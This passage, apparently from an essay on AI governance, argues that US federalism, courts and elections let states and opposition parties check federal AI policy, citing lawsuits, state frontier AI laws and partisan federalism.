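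Courts also restrain Washington without the states' help. Legion Legaltech, a private company, challenged the order against Anthropic. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for information about the government's review of advanced models. A unitary democracy with good courts could allow both lawsuits.

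National elections can change AI policy too. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November midterms, a loss Smith connects to the new balance of power in Congress. Share prices fall for many reasons, but investors evidently thought the result might matter.

Party competition may partly explain why states use their power. Law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen argued in *Partisan Federalism* (2014) that states often challenge Washington because the party out of power nationally still governs some of them. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors when they passed their frontier AI laws under a Republican president. But party rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because Illinois's bill passed almost unanimously and Republican-led Florida has sued OpenAI.

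Federalism still adds a check that elections and courts alone do not provide. In a unitary country, a party that loses a national election can criticize the government and wait for the next election. In the US, it can also pass binding laws in the states it controls, and its attorneys general can investigate and sue companies. California enacted SB 53 less than a year after Democrats lost the presidency and the Senate.

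Federalism gives local governments legal powers they can use to slow AI development, and elections and courts let them use those powers against the central government. A party-state that copied only the division of powers, and still chose every local leader, would gain very little of this check. The US could lose most of it without changing its Constitution if the same party governed in Washington and in the large states and wanted faster AI development in both.
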